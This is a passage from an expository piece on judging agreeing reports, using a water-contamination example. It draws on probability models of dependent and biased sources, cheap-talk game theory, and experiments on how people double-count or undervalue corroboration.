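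To include Danny, the listener needs to know how likely he is to predict a storm for each combination of what the friends said. The authors set this probability at 70% if both friends predicted a storm, 50% if one did and 30% if neither did. Danny's report is then equally informative whether the friends heard one forecast or two. The authors attribute this to using the same table in both cases, but it depends on their choice of numbers, because each friend who predicts a storm adds the same 20 percentage points. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, his report would raise the probability of a storm to 82% if they had heard separate forecasts and 76% if they had heard the same one, as in the original example.

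This does not answer their deeper objection. The table has to describe how Danny actually uses what he hears, including whether he allows for the friends having heard the same forecast. The network cannot work that out, because its probabilities are the listener's beliefs about Danny, not Danny's own. In a group where everyone talks to everyone, the listener would need such a table for each person. The usual networks also do not allow loops, so they cannot represent circular reporting directly, and people seldom know who has been talking to whom. Pilditch and colleagues add that many simulations of social networks avoid the problem by treating all of a person's sources as independent, so the simulated people count the same evidence twice and become too confident.

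### When unanimity lowers confidence

In the common-origin example, asking more sources would not have helped the official much. If the chance that they all share an origin stays at 50%, the probability of contamination is 40% after two agreeing reports, 41% after three, 40% after four and 34% after ten. Ten independent sources would all report a real contamination only about one time in nine, so when ten agree, they probably share an origin.

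A single dissenting source can make the others more convincing. The probability of contamination is 38% if all five sources report it, but 88% if four report it and one denies it, because the five cannot then all be repeating the same engineer.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. Witnesses look at six people, one of whom is the suspect, and try to pick out the person who committed the crime. The paper used an experiment in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when the culprit was present. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses picked somebody. The paper assumes that these choices fell evenly on all six people, so a witness would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time.

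They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. The authors chose the 1% and the 90% for illustration. With a 50% prior probability of guilt, the results for unanimous witnesses are:

| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | Probability of guilt | Probability that the line-up was biased |
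|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 9% |
| 5 | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | 59% | 83% |

A hypothetical set of 20,000 line-ups, each with ten witnesses and half with a guilty suspect, shows why confidence falls. In the 9,900 fair line-ups with a guilty suspect, each witness has little more than an even chance of picking the suspect, so all ten do so in only about 14. In the fair line-ups with an innocent suspect, all ten almost never do. Only 200 line-ups are biased, but all ten witnesses pick the suspect in about 70 of them, and in half of those the suspect is innocent. So of the 84 line-ups in which all ten witnesses pick the suspect, about 49 have a guilty suspect.

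A much smaller risk of bias has a similar effect. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence is highest with five unanimous witnesses, and Gunn and colleagues find that ten are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The bias in this model is a hidden failure, an unnoticed fault that makes all sources report the same thing whatever the truth is. The official could face one if, for instance, all three sources bought test kits from the same faulty batch. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault that makes every source report contamination, and that the sources are otherwise independent. Three agreeing reports then raise the probability of contamination to 76% instead of 88%. Four would raise it to 80%, but ten would raise it only to 56%, and with still more it would fall towards the prior probability of 10%. In the common-origin example, the probability could not fall below 31%, because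 the engineer's report was still evidence.

#### Does the result depend on the model?

In his blog post *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that Gunn and colleagues had no data from real police line-ups. He suspected that their conclusion depended heavily on an assumption of independence. He liked the mathematics but could not believe that more agreement would make witnesses no better than a random guess.

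The result depends on particular assumptions, including that the fault affects all the witnesses together. If each witness separately had a 1% chance of being biased, agreement among ten of them would make guilt practically certain.

Another is that sources agree more often when the fault is present than when everything works and the claim is true. In the line-up model, the rates are 90% and 52%. If witnesses in a fair line-up recognised a guilty suspect 95% of the time, extra witnesses would keep raising confidence.

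Gelman was also right about independence. The model treats witnesses in a fair line-up as independent, but they may all have had a good view of the crime, or all had a bad one. Suppose each witness would recognise the culprit 94% of the time in half of the cases and only 10% of the time in the other half. The average is still 52%, but ten witnesses would now agree on a guilty suspect quite often. With everything else unchanged, their agreement makes guilt about 99% likely, rather than the 59% in the original model.

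Finally, in the model, a biased line-up provides no evidence at all. Gunn and colleagues use an example about Roman pottery to discuss a faulty test that still distinguishes slightly between the two possibilities. With such a test, confidence falls for a while and then rises again as results accumulate. They acknowledge that real bias comes in degrees, and that the outcome depends heavily on how common each degree is.

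The figure of 59% for ten witnesses is therefore not an estimate for real trials. A weaker conclusion requires far fewer assumptions. If a fault could make every source agree regardless of the truth, no number of agreeing reports can justify more confidence than the chance of that fault allows. Gunn and colleagues give the example of cryptographic software, which often tests whether a large number is prime by repeating a check that catches at least three quarters of non-primes each time. Programmers repeat it until the calculated risk of error is 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a random memory fault could make the program accept every number. The chance of this happening over a month is more than 2⁸⁰ times greater than the calculated risk, and repeating the check does not reduce it.

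#### An ancient rule and a real case

The Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, contains a statement that if the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court, unanimously finds a defendant guilty, the defendant goes free. For most capital crimes the court had 23 judges. Gunn and colleagues applied their model to this court, with error rates from research on juries. With a 1% chance of biased proceedings, 23 votes for guilt out of 23 would make guilt about 59% likely, 22 votes would make it 79% likely, and 20 votes 99%. They admit that the judges talked to each other and so were not independent.

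It is uncertain whether the rule rested on this kind of reasoning. The Talmud's explanation, quoted in the paper, is that a court must put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding points for the defence. A commenter on Gelman's post argued that the statement came from one rabbi, and that readers generally take it to mean that courts must stay open to new evidence, not that a unanimous verdict is wrong.

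The case of Adolf Beck shows that many honest witnesses can make the same mistake. In 1896 a London court convicted Beck of swindling women out of their jewellery, after about ten women had identified him. The swindler was a man known as John Smith, who looked like Beck. In the line-up, Beck was reportedly the only man with grey hair and a moustache. He served his sentence even though prison records from Smith's earlier conviction described a circumcised man and Beck was not circumcised. In 1904 several more women identified Beck, and a jury convicted him again. He went free only because the police caught Smith while Beck was waiting to be sentenced. The same resemblance had misled both groups of witnesses, although the second group had not copied the first.

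## How much is agreement worth when the sources have interests of their own?

The official has so far treated each source's rates, 0.8 and 0.2, as fixed. But a source with something to gain chooses what to report based on what it expects the official to do. Suppose the contractor cared only about selling tests and knew that the official would order more after every report of contamination. It would then report contamination whether or not there was any. Both of its rates would rise to 1, so its reports would be worthless as evidence.

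Economists study this problem with models of cheap talk, which are messages that are free to send and the listener cannot check. They look for an equilibrium, in which the listener interprets the messages correctly and responds as well as possible, and no source would gain by sending a different message.

### One interested source

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a single biased source can convey. Suppose the official has decided to close the supply and must choose for how long. The campaign group knows the right length, but the official knows only that it is between 0 and 100 hours, with every length equally likely. The official wants to match the right length, while the group wants a closure 10 hours longer. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual length and the length it wants.

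The official cannot take an exact figure from the group at face value, because the group would add 10 hours to it. If the official subtracted 10 hours, the group would add 20.

However, the group can credibly say whether the right length is above or below 30 hours. If it says "below", the official chooses 15 hours, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the official chooses 65. When the right length is exactly 30, the group wants 40, which is 25 hours from either choice, so it has no preference. It prefers 15 when the right length is shorter than 30, and 65 when it is longer. The group would still like a slightly longer closure, but falsely saying "above" would add 50 hours, which is more than it wants.

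For a bias of *b* hours, the same calculation gives a cutoff of 50 − 2*b*. The cutoff reaches zero at a bias of 25 hours, a quarter of the whole range, and a source with at least that much bias conveys nothing.

A source with a smaller bias can make finer distinctions. Krishna and Morgan (1999) give an example in *A Model of Expertise* that corresponds to a bias of 2.5 hours. A source with that bias can distinguish four ranges: 0 to 10 hours, 10 to 30, 30 to 60, and 60 to 100. The ranges get wider in the direction the source favours, so it is more precise about small problems than about large ones.

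Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that, in a yes-or-no decision, if a source always wants the listener to take the same action, no equilibrium conveys any information about whether to take it. Even when a source could convey something, there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores the source and the source has no reason to say anything meaningful.

Such a source may still be useful for comparisons. Wolitzky describes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, if the contractor earns the same for testing any well, the official can trust the contractor on which of two wells looks worse, but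 not on whether either needs testing.

### Adding a second source

Krishna and Morgan then add a second source. Both sources know the truth exactly, and the second hears the first's report before giving its own. In one example, both want a longer closure than the official does, one by 2.5 hours and the other by about 11. The typical error below is the square root of the expected loss, converted to hours.

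| Whom the official heeds | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.0833 | 29 hours |
| The more biased source | 0.0332 | 18 hours |
| The less biased source | 0.0083 | 9 hours |
| Both, if neither knows about the other | 0.0081 | 9 hours |
| Both, if each knows about the other | 0.0247 | 16 hours |

Heeding both sources is worse than heeding only the less biased one, unless neither knows about the other. The first source can exaggerate a little, because the second wants an even longer closure and will go along with it. In the best equilibrium that uses both sources, the more biased one decides when to report the top range, which now runs from 34 to 100 hours instead of 60 to 100. Krishna and Morgan prove that a second source with a bias in the same direction, and at least as large, never improves on the first. (They consider only equilibria in which a worse problem never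 leads to a shorter closure.)

The official can avoid the harm by ignoring the second source. The result also assumes that the second source has no information that the first lacks. Real sources see different things, so a second one may help for the reasons given in earlier sections, even if it has the same bias as the first.

Whether the sources speak in turn also matters. Suppose the official asks them separately and promises to follow the shorter recommendation. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, so both can be honest. But Krishna and Morgan note that complete honesty no longer holds if the sources' own observations contain even slight errors.

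A second source helps more if it is biased in the opposite direction. Suppose the town's current water company speaks first and the campaign group speaks second. The company loses money during a closure, while the group wants 10 extra hours. The official follows the company unless the group proposes a closure at least 20 hours longer than the company does, in which case the official follows the group.

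If the right length is 50 hours, the group wants 60. When the company honestly says 50, the group can accept that or object and get at least 70. Objecting brings it no closer to 60, so it has no reason to object. If the company says 45, the group does better by objecting and getting 65, which leaves the company with a longer closure than if it had told the truth. This works for any right length below 80 hours, however biased the company is. Above 80 the group cannot object, because an objection adds at least 20 hours and closures cannot exceed 100.

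But the official has to know the group's bias fairly well. If the group really wanted 15 extra hours, it would object even to an honest report of 50 and get a closure of 70.

In this case, Krishna and Morgan define an extremist as a source whose bias is at least half the range, or 50 hours. Two extremists convey nothing, even if they disagree. If only one source is an extremist, the order can matter. When an extremist who wants shorter closures speaks first and a source that wants 33 extra hours speaks second, the official learns the truth whenever it is below 33 hours, but learns nothing if they speak in the reverse order. In the published version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (2001) add that letting opponents rebut each other can reveal the truth completely.

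Neither source in that example would convey anything alone. This does not contradict Huemer's proof that reports worthless on their own are also worthless together, because the proof takes each source's reporting rates as given, and here having an opponent changes what the first source says.

### Asking each source about a different question

If the official has more than one question to settle, it may be possible to rely on each source only for the questions where it has nothing to gain. Suppose the official has to decide how many tests to order and how much replacement water to buy. The contractor wants extra tests but doesn't care about the water, while the rival supplier wants to sell extra water but doesn't care about the tests. If both know the right answers, the official can follow the supplier on tests and the contractor on water, so that each influences only the decision on which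 its interests match the official's.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that such arrangements are possible in almost all cases with several dimensions and more than one source, however large the conflict of interest.

Two sources can still help if each is biased on both of the original questions. For example, one adviser may want to move money from tests to water but not care about the total, while another wants equal increases in both but does not care about the split. The official can ask the first about the total budget and the second about how to divide it.

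The construction fails if both sources want to move the decisions in exactly the same direction. It can also fail when some combinations of answers are impossible. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) give the example of two investment advisers, one arguing strongly for stocks and the other for bonds. An investor may realise that no economic conditions would justify buying a lot of both, but not know which adviser to disbelieve.

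### Statements against interest

The same ideas explain why a statement against a source's own interest is strong evidence. Wolitzky notes that a source known to exaggerate can credibly "confess" that the problem is as small as possible, because it would gain nothing by lying about that. According to *Good Lies* (2019), Morgan and Stocken similarly found in 2003 that when investors are unsure of financial analysts' motives, the analysts can truthfully reveal only bad news.

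Le Quement discusses medical experts who may be tempted to recommend the most profitable procedure, although many give honest advice. Suppose a fifth of doctors always recommend an operation, and the rest recommend it exactly when the patient needs it. A recommendation to operate then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. Advice against operating is conclusive, because only an honest doctor would give it.

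If three doctors recommend the operation and their motives are unrelated, the combined ratio is 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. But if they all work for a clinic whose bonus scheme tempts either all of them or none, the combined ratio is still only 5.

We can make a similar calculation for the water supply. Suppose for the moment that the contractor reports contamination 95% of the time when it is present and 50% of the time when it is not. The water company, which would lose money, admits to contamination 30% of the time when it is present and reports it by mistake 1% of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratios are 1.9 for the contractor and 30 for the company. With a prior probability of 10% and independent errors, the results are:

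| Who reports contamination | Probability of contamination |
|---|---|
| The contractor | 17% |
| The contractor and another source with the same rates | 29% |
| The water company | 77% |
| The contractor and the water company | 86% |

The agreement between the contractor and the company, who are opponents, is strong evidence here mainly because the company's admission goes against its own interest. The admission strengthens the contractor's report much more than the report strengthens the admission.

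Denials work the other way round. If the water company denies contamination, the probability falls only from 10% to 7%, because the company would usually deny it anyway. A denial from the contractor lowers the probability to about 1%.

### Collusion, selective reporting and reputation

The official can treat a statement as against a source's interest only if they understand that interest correctly. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the water company secretly wants a closure, perhaps because it has made a deal with the rival supplier, and would report contamination whether or not there was any. The likelihood ratio of its admission then falls from 30 to 5.6, and the admission raises the probability of contamination to 38% instead of 77%.

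Following the shorter recommendation also fails when sources collude, since two sources that both want a longer closure can agree to add the same number of hours. Vespa and Wilson mention the London Interbank Offered Rate, an interest rate used in many contracts. Banks reported their borrowing costs, and the published rate was an average that left out the highest and lowest reports. This limited how far one dishonest bank could move the rate, but investigators alleged that bankers had colluded.

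An interested party can also produce agreement among honest sources by choosing which of their reports to pass on. Suppose the campaign group asks ten independent testers, each with the original rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and forwards three positive results without mentioning the others. It would find at least three positives in 32% of towns with clean water and in almost all towns with contaminated water. The three reports together have a likelihood ratio of about 3, lower than the 4 for a single unselected report, and the probability of contamination is only 26%.

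Concern for reputation can make sources more honest. The laboratory result will arrive in five days, so a supplier that invents contamination may soon lose customers' trust. But it can also make sources agree for the wrong reasons. Krishna and Morgan cite research on experts who care only about seeming right. When such experts speak in turn, they may ignore their own information and repeat what earlier experts said. An honest campaign group known for alarmism might also keep quiet about a real problem to avoid confirming that reputation. And a source that expects to need the official's trust later may admit to something small now, so an admission that does the source little harm is weaker evidence than one that harms it more.

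### Experiments with two interested sources

People in experiments are often more honest than the theory predicts. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) reports that in earlier studies with one source, senders told the truth more often than was in their interest, and receivers believed them too readily. Chung and Harbaugh found that receivers partly discounted biased recommendations, and that revealing a source's incentives could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice.

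Vespa and Wilson tested Battaglini's construction on 249 students in New York. The computer picked a point on each of two circles. Each circle had 360 positions, so there were 129,600 possible pairs. Two senders saw the true pair, and each recommended a pair to a receiver who knew their biases. Each player earned more the closer the receiver's choice was to that player's target, which for the receiver was the true pair.

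In the easiest arrangement, each sender was unbiased on one circle and wanted the receiver to be 60 degrees off on the other, so the receiver only had to follow the unbiased sender on each circle. In the last five rounds, receivers got the combination exactly right in 58 of 240 choices (24%). On average, they closed 77% of the distance between an uninformed choice and the truth.

In two other arrangements, both senders were biased on both circles. In theory, the receiver can still find the exact truth, but receivers did so in only one of 665 choices. They closed 56% of the distance in one arrangement and 39% in the other.

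In the harder of these arrangements, the senders wanted to move the receiver 45 degrees in opposite directions on the first circle and 45 degrees in the same direction on the second. Their disagreement on the first circle shows how much they are exaggerating in total. If their recommendations there are 120 degrees apart, the receiver should subtract half of that, 60 degrees, from the average recommendation on the second circle. Receivers instead treated the two circles as separate problems.

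Receivers did rather better within each circle. When the senders were biased in opposite directions, most receivers gave more weight to the less biased sender when averaging. When the senders were biased in the same direction, 51% of receivers in one arrangement and 62% in the other took the more modest recommendation and adjusted it further. A large minority averaged the two, which leaves the shared bias in place.

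Vespa and Wilson calculate that in the harder arrangement, the best rule combining both circles would have closed 72% of the distance, and the best rule treating them separately would have closed 59%. Receivers closed 39%, so they lost more by handling each circle imperfectly than by failing to combine them. Some of the loss from imperfect handling may be specific to circles, because receivers sometimes chose a point on the wrong side.

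Lai and colleagues used a much simpler task with four possible states, such as "left and up". Their 2014 draft, *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, reports that receivers identified the state 39% of the time with one sender and 48% with two, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When each sender's interests always matched the receiver's on one of the two dimensions, the figures were 45% and 73%.

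The biggest improvement came from limiting what the senders could say. In the game where two senders had achieved 48%, the researchers let one sender say only "left" or "right" and the other only "up" or "down". Receivers then identified the state 84% of the time, although nobody's interests had changed. This suggests that an official should ask each source only the question on which their interests match, rather than ask for a general opinion and try to pick out the useful part. However, the task was simple, and somebody had already worked out which question suited each sender.

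Bayindir and colleagues studied the official's situation more directly in *Cheap Talk Games with Two-Senders and Different Modes of Communication* (2020). Two senders knew which of two payoff tables was in use and sent messages about it to a receiver, who then chose an action. The senders always wanted the receiver to choose wrongly, so in theory their messages should carry no information and receivers should follow agreeing messages half the time.

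The 92 participants followed agreeing messages 56.5% of the time when the senders wrote simultaneously and 59.6% when the second sender saw the first one's message. Only the second figure was significantly above 50%. The paper describes this as excessive trust, but agreeing messages were true 58.2% of the time in the simultaneous game and 54.5% in the sequential one, so always following them would have been slightly better than chance.

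The simultaneous result is about what the earlier formula for independent sources predicts. Senders told the truth 54% of the time, and two independent sources with that accuracy would be right 58% of the time when they agree. So agreement between two people who both wanted to mislead the receiver was very weak evidence.

Opposed senders may not help as much in practice as they do in theory. Bayindir and colleagues cite an experiment by Minozzi and Woon in which senders spoke in turn. Adding a second sender did not change how much information receivers got, whether the senders' interests were aligned or competing.

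### The three sources on the water supply

The rival supplier, the campaign group and the contractor would all gain from a closure. If they cared about nothing else, their agreement would leave the probability of contamination at 10%. But each also has reasons to be honest, so the probability is somewhere between 10% and the 88% for independent sources.

Suppose each source still reports contamination 80% of the time when it is present and 20% of the time when it is absent, but half of its false alarms come from a temptation that all three share. In 10% of cases, perhaps when the press is paying attention and water prices are high, all three report contamination whether or not it is present. Otherwise they are independent. Three agreeing reports then have a likelihood ratio of 5.2, instead of 64 for fully independent sources, and the probability of contamination is 36%. If three quarters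 of the false alarms came from the shared temptation, the probability would be 28%, which is lower than the 31% after a single report.

These figures resemble those for a hidden failure in the previous section, but the official can do more about a motive than about an unknown fault. For example, the official could announce that another firm will do any follow-up tests, which would remove the contractor's main reason to exaggerate. The official could also question the sources separately, before they hear each other's answers, and ask the contractor which part of the network looks worst.

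Above all, the official should ask someone who would lose from a closure, such as the water company. If half of the three sources' false alarms are shared, and the company's errors are unrelated to theirs, an admission by the company would raise the probability of contamination from 36% to about 95%, or to 76% if there is a 5% chance that the company secretly wants a closure. A denial would lower the probability only to 29%.

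## How do people weigh agreeing reports in experiments?

The calculations so far describe what the official should conclude from agreeing reports, but people in experiments make two opposite errors. They often count the same evidence twice when several reports share an origin, and they often give too little weight to reports that are independent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann paid people in Bonn, mostly students, to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates. Another saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Both groups could work out the same four numbers, so they should have made the same guesses.

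In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the group with averages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. To recover B's estimate, they had to double 10.5 and subtract 12, which gives 9. The best guess is the average of the original four estimates, 7.75. Averaging the four messages gives 9.88, because A's estimate is part of every message and gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

The median guess was 8 among people who saw the separate estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the averages. In nine out of ten rounds, the two groups' guesses differed significantly in the direction expected from double counting. In the basic version, with 47 people in each group, this mistake cost those who saw the averages about €2.70 each, nearly half of what people typically earned from their guesses.

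Double counting does not make guesses too high or too low on average, since A's estimate is right on average, but it makes them depend too much on the error in A's estimate. It happened to help in this round, where the true number was 10. Over many rounds, someone who averages the messages does only as well as someone with 2.3 independent estimates, even though the messages contain four.

The messages also look more consistent than the estimates behind them, because the messages range from 6 to 12 while the estimates range from 0 to 12. Enke and Zimmermann cite Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 remark that correlated sources tend to agree and may therefore create an "illusion of validity". The overlap between sources can make people more confident even though it weakens the evidence.

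To measure the mistake, Enke and Zimmermann gave each person a score, with 0 for removing the overlap completely and 1 for simply averaging the messages. According to their appendix, the median score was 0.68 in the group with averages and 0.05 in the group without. Most people corrected for the overlap either almost fully or hardly at all, and those with better school grades and intelligence-test results tended to correct more.

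Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people can do the sums, but don't notice the overlap or don't realise that they can remove it. A version with two computers and one average was very easy, because the average of A and B was already the right answer, and the median score was zero. When the researchers added two more messages made from the same two estimates, the average score rose by 0.34, even though one message still gave the right answer. In another version, 47 people saw the separate estimates in some rounds and the averages in others, and were told to watch which they were getting. This cut the average score by about half.

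### When many articles cite one expert

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) used material closer to ordinary reading. They showed 240 people invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. A third of the participants read one article that said it would and one that said it would not. Another third read one unfavourable article and four favourable ones, which cited four different experts. The final third also read one unfavourable article and four favourable ones, but the favourable articles all cited the same expert. Everyone then rated their confidence that the economy would improve, from 0 to 100.

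The researchers repeated the design with new groups of 240. The table shows how many points the four favourable reports added, compared with reading one report on each side.

| Topic | Four sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| A Swedish tax policy, in student essays | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, with a question about sources first | 14 | 11 |
| A bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

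In the first three versions, one expert cited four times was nearly as persuasive as four experts, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Participants could pick out the names of the sources well above chance, so forgetting the sources does not explain this. The effect remained among people who named every source correctly.

This may not be a mistake. If Coady is right about people who choose their forecasters well, an expert whom four journalists all chose may be unusually good. Yousif and colleagues tried to rule this out with the student essays, since students could not have checked the economics. All the favourable essays also contained the same six facts, so reading more of them gave participants no new arguments. But the researchers accept that participants may have thought the students picked the most convincing source.

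In another version with 240 people, the researchers asked beforehand which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose articles with different sources, a third saw no difference and 16% preferred articles with the same source. Those who chose different sources still gained 14 points from a single repeated expert, compared with 20 from four experts. Yousif and colleagues treat this as the same illusion because the gap was not significant. But the comparison involved only 79 people, too few to rule out that they partly corrected for the repetition.

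The bear was different because a sighting needs no expertise. A reader can easily see that four articles about one student's sighting describe a single event. With an economic forecast, frequent citation can look like a sign of the expert's standing. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues note that participants in earlier studies often explained that they thought the expert must be especially credible because so many people cited them.

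The same paper tested whether repetition keeps raising people's confidence. Participants read invented social media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one for and one against. They then read nine further posts in favour, in three batches, which cited either a new expert each time or the same expert throughout. Among the 132 people analysed, the first batch raised confidence by similar amounts in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising in the group with new experts but levelled off in the group with the same expert. A second experiment, with 146 people and mostly unfavourable posts, found much the same. So people do eventually discount repetition, but the official has only three reports, and repetition was still raising confidence at about that number.

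People also differ a good deal in how they weigh agreeing reports. For *How Convincing Is a Crowd* (2025), Alister and colleagues had 78 American adults each judge 60 real claims using mock social media posts. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus, and most did so whether or not the posters had used separate sources. Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23% consistently gave more weight to separate sources.

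### Giving real corroboration too little weight

Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, gave 60 people a problem in which the right answer gives more weight to agreement. A manager finds petty cash missing and wants to know whether somebody stole it. One employee, Chris, reports a theft in 95% of the cases where one has happened. Alan, Brad, David and Edward each do so in only 15%. All five also report a theft in 10% of the cases where there was none.

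Chris's report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, and a report from any of the others has a ratio of 1.5. Alan's report is weak evidence, but he is still more likely to report a theft if there was one than if there wasn't. If Chris and Alan both report a theft, the ratio is 14.25, the highest of the five combinations that participants had to rank.

Only 8 of the 60 people ranked Chris and Alan first, while 22 chose Chris alone and 29 chose the four weaker witnesses together, whose combined ratio is about 5. Most people seem to have looked for either the best witness or the most witnesses. Five ranked all the combinations correctly, but average confidence in the rankings was 82%. At least 19 people must have ranked the pair above Chris alone, because the paper's table shows that 19 ranked Chris alone last. The paper's claim that only the 8 who ranked the pair first did so is therefore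 wrong.

Estimates are more informative than rankings. In a 2023 paper with the same main title, Phillips and colleagues asked another 60 people to estimate the probability of theft, starting from 50%.

| Who reports a theft | Correct answer | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Edward | 60% | 58.5% |
| Brad and David | 69% | 60% |
| Alan, Brad, David and Edward | 84% | 65.5% |
| Chris | 90% | 90% |
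| Chris and Alan | 93% | 86.5% |
| Chris, Alan and Edward | 96% | 89% |

Participants judged single reports well but undervalued every combination. When weaker witnesses supported Chris, a stronger witness, the median estimate was lower than for Chris alone, a statistically significant difference. Depending on the comparison, 32% to 42% of participants lowered their estimate when a weaker report was added.

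Some participants may have been averaging. Averaging 90% for Chris and 60% for Alan gives 75%, so Alan's support seems to weaken the case. Others may have thought that a case is only as strong as its strongest witness, which would explain estimates that stayed the same. But neither approach explains why most people raised their estimate when David joined Brad, or when four weak witnesses replaced two. Phillips and colleagues conclude that people have particular trouble combining the number of reports with differences in reliability.

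The four weaker witnesses' reports should have multiplied the odds by 5.1, but the median estimate implies a multiplication by only 1.9. That is what 1.6 independent reports would justify. It would also be about right for four witnesses whose errors had a correlation of 0.5. People who are used to colleagues repeating each other's gossip might reasonably expect a correlation like that, but in this task the manager had collected each statement separately.

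### Do people revise their trust in a source?

In the model by Bovens and Hartmann that the official used earlier, a surprising report lowers trust in its source, and agreement from other sources restores that trust. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, tested this on 100 people in Britain and the United States. Participants first estimated the chance that the UK stock market would crash within six months. Three economists then predicted a crash one after another, each with complete certainty.

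As the model predicts, participants' trust in the first economist fell after the first prediction and recovered as the other two economists agreed. Trust in the first economist rose as much as trust in the other two, although the first had said nothing more. When three biologists predicted something participants already expected, a growing salmon population in Norway, trust hardly changed.

The participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same economic models. Everyone considered both the possibility that the school was good and the possibility that it was bad, but some read the good one first and others the bad one.

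| | Chance of a crash | Trust in the economists |
|---|---|---|
| Before any prediction | 29% | 64% |
| After three predictions | 65% | 62% |
| If they shared a good school | 55% | 56% |
| If they shared a bad school | 32% | 34% |

Learning about a bad school removed nearly all the effect of the three predictions. The same team repeated the study with another 100 people in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) and again found that trust fell and then recovered. A second experiment, also with 100 people, did not specify whether the school was good or bad. Learning that the experts had been to the same school still lowered belief and trust, while learning that they had been to different schools did not.

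This is the right direction for a yes-or-no claim. Suppose the official's three sources are either all reliable, with probability 0.6, or all answering at random. If the water is contaminated, all three report it with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5³, or 0.65. If it is clean, they all report contamination with probability 0.4 × 0.5³, or 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 13 instead of 64, and the probability of contamination is 59% instead of 88%.

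The result for the good school is harder to reconcile with the model. If the official learned that all three sources came from a school whose graduates are reliable 90% of the time, the sources' agreement should become more convincing, because each source is more trustworthy, but participants became less convinced. They may have been responding to the detail that the economists used the same models, which is a second kind of dependence, or they may distrust sources that have a lot in common.

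Madsen and colleagues tested whether people change their beliefs in the right direction, but didn't test whether they change them enough. We can roughly check this with the 2018 figures by assuming, as the model does, that an unreliable economist's forecast is no better than a coin flip. With trust at 64%, one prediction of a crash should raise its probability from 29% to 65%, and three independent predictions should raise it to 97%. Participants' average estimate reached 65% only after all three. So they may have undervalued corroboration here too, unless they already suspected that economists tend to make the same mistakes.

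### What decides which error appears?

People double-count less when something draws their attention to the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann found that a hint to think carefully about what the computers passing on the averages were doing worked about as well as alternating the two kinds of message. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which separate sources persuaded people more than a repeated one, but only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were separate. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, an account of that research, adds that explaining how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions also helps.

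People can recognise that one report depends on another and still fail to allow for it. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch asked 465 people about a warehouse fire that an investigator named Eric had reported as arson (*Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, 2025). Participants could consult Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who had not. Most preferred Jimmy, except when both men worked for different companies from Eric's and examined different evidence, when many thought either would do. Yet when participants read the reports, Jimmy's agreement changed their estimates no more than Robert's.

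The design may have hidden a difference, because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine having seen only Eric's and Jimmy's. But the result matches what Yousif and colleagues found when they asked people about sources in the abstract. An official who knows that independent reports are better may still need to write down how much less weight to give a dependent one.

People seem to weigh corroboration differently when reports arrive one at a time rather than together. In 2025, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch gave 60 new participants the petty cash problem one witness at a time. After each report, participants said whether theft was now more likely, less likely or equally likely, and then estimated its probability. When Alan backed up Chris, 28 people answered "more likely", 27 saw no change and 5 answered "less likely". The median estimate rose from 89.5% to 90%, so Alan's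 support no longer counted against Chris, but it barely raised the estimate. Only about a third of participants gave the right answer at every step.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the order. The new version also asked people directly how each report should change their belief, and each estimate started from the previous one, which may have discouraged people from lowering it. Later speakers may also just be following earlier ones, and Richardson et al. (2025) call the evidence mixed on whether people watch out for this.

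How a source's reliability is described probably matters as well. A witness who reports only 15% of thefts sounds like one who is right 15% of the time, especially next to a witness with a figure of 95%. Participants seemed to avoid this mistake when Edward reported alone, since their median estimate was close to the correct 60%. If they made it at all, they made it when they had to combine a weak witness with a strong one. By contrast, people readily placed less trust in economists from a school with a reputation for "sloppy teaching", a description they could understand without arithmetic.

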